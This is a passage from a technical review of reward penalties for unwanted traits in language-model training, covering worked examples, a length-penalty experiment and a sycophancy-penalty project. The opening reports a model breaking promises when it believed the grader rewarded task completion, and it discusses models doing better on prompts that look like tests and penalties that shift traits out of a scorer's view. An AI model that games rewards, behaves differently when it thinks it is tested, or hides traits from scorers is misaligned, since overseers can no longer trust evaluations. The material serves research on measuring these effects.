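Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual one gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. Some of the difference existed before the model learned to hack, because the documents had already made it do worse on the monitoring test. A model's statements about reward hacking therefore poorly predict how learning to hack will change it.

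The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task (87% against 40%), but less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty (9% against 24%). A test under only one of these beliefs would have found either a large decline in honesty or an improvement.

Greater attention to the grader could also raise scores in the beneficial-trait study, if the model behaves better when a prompt resembles a graded test. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed this with 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. The trained model did better on 14 of them, with an average gain of 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. The two groups measure different things, so the gap may not be due to the model recognising tests. Training two copies of the model on opposite beliefs about the grader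 would be a more direct check.

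## Penalising an unwanted trait and measuring the result

If an unwanted trait rises during training, the obvious response is to subtract it from the reward:

new reward = r(x,a) − λ s(x,a)

Here λ sets how strongly the trait is penalised. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising, and Shi and colleagues avoided a penalty by adding unanswerable problems to the training data. A penalty makes the trait score part of the reward. The score then becomes harder to trust, because training favours any answer that scores low, whether it lacks the trait or the scorer misses it.

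Suppose 20% of a model's answers are openly deferential, 20% are subtly deferential and 60% are not deferential. The scorer catches only the open kind, the answers otherwise earn equal rewards, and λ is twice β. By the formula for the ideal policy, the penalty multiplies the odds of an openly deferential answer by e^−2, or about 0.14:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Openly deferential | 20% | 3.3% |
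| Subtly deferential | 20% | 24.2% |
| Not deferential | 60% | 72.5% |
| Deference according to the scorer | 20% | 3.3% |
| True deference | 40% | 27.5% |

Deference fell by about a third, but the scorer shows a fall of more than four fifths. Training removed the answers that the scorer could detect, so its sensitivity dropped from 50% to 12%. Correcting for the original sensitivity gives an estimated deference rate of 6.5%, which is still far too low.

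A penalty can also move other traits, even if the scorer is perfect. Under weak optimisation, the change in another trait z is approximately

(1/β) × mean over prompts of [Cov(r, z) − λ Cov(s, z)]

The second term, the effect of the penalty, raises any trait that is less common in answers with more of the penalised trait. For example, if long answers contain more hedging than short ones, a penalty on length will tend to make the model sound more confident.

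### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a length penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They trained it with GRPO on general requests, using a public reward model and subtracting λ points from its score for every 100 tokens. They ran four seeds at each λ setting (0, 4 and 8). Each run had 600 updates, with four completions per prompt and a β of 0.02.

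They then tested the final checkpoints on several traits. For open questions, they gave the model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked it to state how likely each answer was to be right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
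| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The second-to-last row compares confidence in a random correct answer with confidence in a random wrong one, so uninformative confidence would give 50%. The last row measures sycophancy, which did not change significantly as the penalty increased.

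The runs without a penalty are the most useful control. They left confidence and accuracy on open questions almost unchanged, so ordinary reward training doesn't explain the changes at λ = 8. A team that measured only length and MMLU would have considered that penalty a success.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as pressure moving from length to confidence, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy.

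The reward model may have contributed to the rise in confidence. Fein and colleagues found that five reward models, including the one in this experiment, give hedged answers lower scores. Hedging also uses tokens, so a length penalty discourages it further. But dropping a hedge doesn't make an answer wrong, so the loss of accuracy needs another explanation. The experiment did not measure whether the model refused more questions, which would also have lowered accuracy.

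The size of the loss is very uncertain. At λ = 8 the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, which suggests that the seeds gave very different results. The team calculated the interval by resampling seeds and questions, which tends to make intervals too narrow with only four seeds. A conventional margin for four runs would be roughly ±20 points, wide enough to include no loss. But a real effect is more likely because accuracy also fell at λ = 4, though by less, and confidence was less informative at λ = 8.

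The side effects also depended on the strength of the penalty. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. Setting λ to 4 returned the length to about its starting level, with side effects that were within the noise or close to it. The clear damage came at λ = 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence of harm from pushing a trait well below its starting level than from cancelling a rise.

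### Fixed answers and fixed prompts

Developers often check a correction to a reward model on a fixed set of saved answers. They might test whether the corrected model still ranks good answers above bad ones, and whether its scores still correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can tell whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another trait. Their argument works like this:

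1. Give every answer three numbers, for its length, its confidence and its real quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length.
2. Choose any fixed set of answers, and compute any scores you like from the two rewards, the three numbers and the real quality.
3. Use these rewards to train four starting models. The models' answers have the same averages, but differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality.
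4. Compare the ideal policy under the corrected reward with the ideal policy under the original one. If the three numbers follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, average confidence changes by −1/β times its correlation with length, and average quality by −1/β times its own correlation with length.

With β = 1, the four starting models give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
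|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another bias has grown |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | The bias has moved and answers are worse |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The scores from step 2 are identical in all four rows because the saved answers and the two rewards are the same. No calculation based on those scores can distinguish the rows, even with more saved answers or more scored traits. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the traits correlate in the starting model's own answers.

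(The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall in the second and third rows. The team's definition counts a change in either direction as a moved bias. The table reverses the sign so that confidence rises, and the proof works the same way.)

The proof does not apply when the saved answers are a sample from the starting model and β is known. Researchers can then reweight the answers by exp(reward/β) to estimate the outcome, as in the forecasts described earlier. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

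Scores on fixed answers can still be a rough guide. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which trained ten reward models of varying quality. The reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of the policies trained on them.

The second half of the proof shows that a team can determine the outcome by training one policy with the correction and one without it, sampling answers from both, and measuring real quality and every other unwanted trait. This is sufficient because the team defines the outcomes by these measurements. In practice, it is hard to find a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of traits. The team would also miss a change that leaves a trait's average the same.

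Fixed evaluation prompts don't have the problem that fixed answers have, because each checkpoint writes new answers to them.

### Published corrections for reward bias

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. A small language model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the highest-scoring one, with and without correction.

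*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On one set of general requests, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model, the correlation changed from 0.07 to −0.14, so a weak bias towards long answers became a stronger bias towards short ones.

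The overall correlation between answer length and reward partly reflects differences between prompts, since some prompts get both longer answers and higher rewards. Picking the best of 64 answers to a prompt and training with GRPO both depend only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. A correction fitted to the overall correlation can therefore look successful but leave, or even create, a length bias among those answers.

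The correction had a small, mixed effect on quality. In length-adjusted head-to-head comparisons, the corrected picks did significantly worse than the uncorrected ones for two reward models, winning 48.2% and 48.7% of the time, and slightly better for two others. On school maths problems, the largest loss of accuracy for any reward model was 3.6 points.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model differently. They compare its internal activations on long and short answers to the same question, then remove the direction that separates them. This brought the within-prompt correlation on the general requests closer to zero for all five reward models. The answers picked after correction won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models, but only 46.2% for the fifth.

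Developers can also overcorrect a reward model before any penalty is added. Newer reward models give padded answers lower scores, which Fein and colleagues attribute to their developers' efforts to remove a preference for long answers.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success:

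- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the two length corrections above, the evidence comes from the team's own tests.
- Twelve reported better answers from the trained policy, but did not measure enough other traits to rule out a moved bias.
- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the trained policy's answers, or did not measure it.

No surveyed work measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although a length penalty seems likely to change it. The survey mostly documents missing evidence, and many of these methods may work well. The standard is also strict, because a detectable change in any other unwanted trait rules out a clean success, even if that trait became less common.

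### A sycophancy penalty with two measurements

A 2026 Stanford course project tested a penalty on sycophancy. A student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two-option science questions in which the user always said they believed the wrong answer. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other also subtracted a judge model's deference score, scaled from 0 to 1.

The student measured deference on 200 new questions with the same judge and with a persona vector. The vector is a direction in the network's activations, found by comparing answers written under instructions to please the user with those written under instructions to be accurate. A higher reading means an answer's activations are more like those of the answers written to please the user.

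| Reward | Judge's score, 0–100 | Internal reading | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −3.0 | −0.06 | +3.5 points |
| With penalty, first seed | −4.4 | +0.29 | +5.0 points |
| With penalty, second seed | −7.5 | +0.22 | +8.0 points |

With the penalty, the judge's sycophancy score fell but the internal reading from the persona vector rose. To find out why, the student had the starting model read the first penalised model's answers. The reading rose by 0.32, almost the same as when the trained model read its own answers. In the Price equation, selection was +0.32 and transmission was −0.03. The rise came from what the model wrote, which scored as less sycophantic with the judge but more sycophantic on the persona vector. There was no sign that the model had become more sycophantic internally while writing less sycophantic text.

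The accuracy figures support the judge's result over the persona vector's. Each question had only two options, so a wrong answer was normally the user's answer, and the penalised models' higher accuracy means they adopted the user's belief less often than before. The persona vector may have measured something else, such as a more polite way of disagreeing. The task can't show whether the models had become better at judging the user's claims, because a model that always contradicted the user would get every question right.

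The student also tried adding the internal reading to the penalty. The reading then fell by 2.76, more than one standard deviation, while the judge's score barely changed and correct answers rose by only half a point. Because the reading was now part of the reward, it was no longer an independent check. The penalty on the reading also had a much wider range than the judge's, so a different weighting might have changed the result.

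This project can't support a general claim about sycophancy penalties. The rises in the internal reading were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the significance tests don't account for variation between training runs. If the readings in the two runs had each drifted up or down at random, both would have risen a quarter of the time. The project is still a useful example of how two reasonable measures of one trait can disagree, raising a question that would have been missed with the first measure alone.

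### A measurement routine

1. **Use one scorer for the penalty and another for evaluation.** A second judge model with the same blind spots adds little, so the evaluation should include some labels from people. Answers from a late checkpoint that the penalty's scorer rates as clean are especially worth labelling, because missed cases collect there.

2. **List the traits that might move before training starts.** Researchers can score the starting model's answers and calculate which traits vary with the penalised one among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour endorsement.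 The models' separate verdicts on who was at fault showed no reliable link with length, so it is worth measuring sycophancy in more than one way.

3. **Train an unpenalised control.** It should use the same prompts and seeds as the penalised runs. Comparing checkpoints with the same KL divergence helps to separate the penalty's effect from general drift.

4. **Try several values of λ.** If a small penalty improves quality and a large one lowers it, the large one is too strong. If every value lowers quality, the penalised trait was probably doing something useful.

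5. **Measure quality as well as traits.** At each checkpoint of the penalised and control runs, report every trait on the list and a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model.

6. **Repeat the comparison with a second starting model.** The same penalty can succeed with one model and fail with another, because the traits may be correlated differently in their answers.
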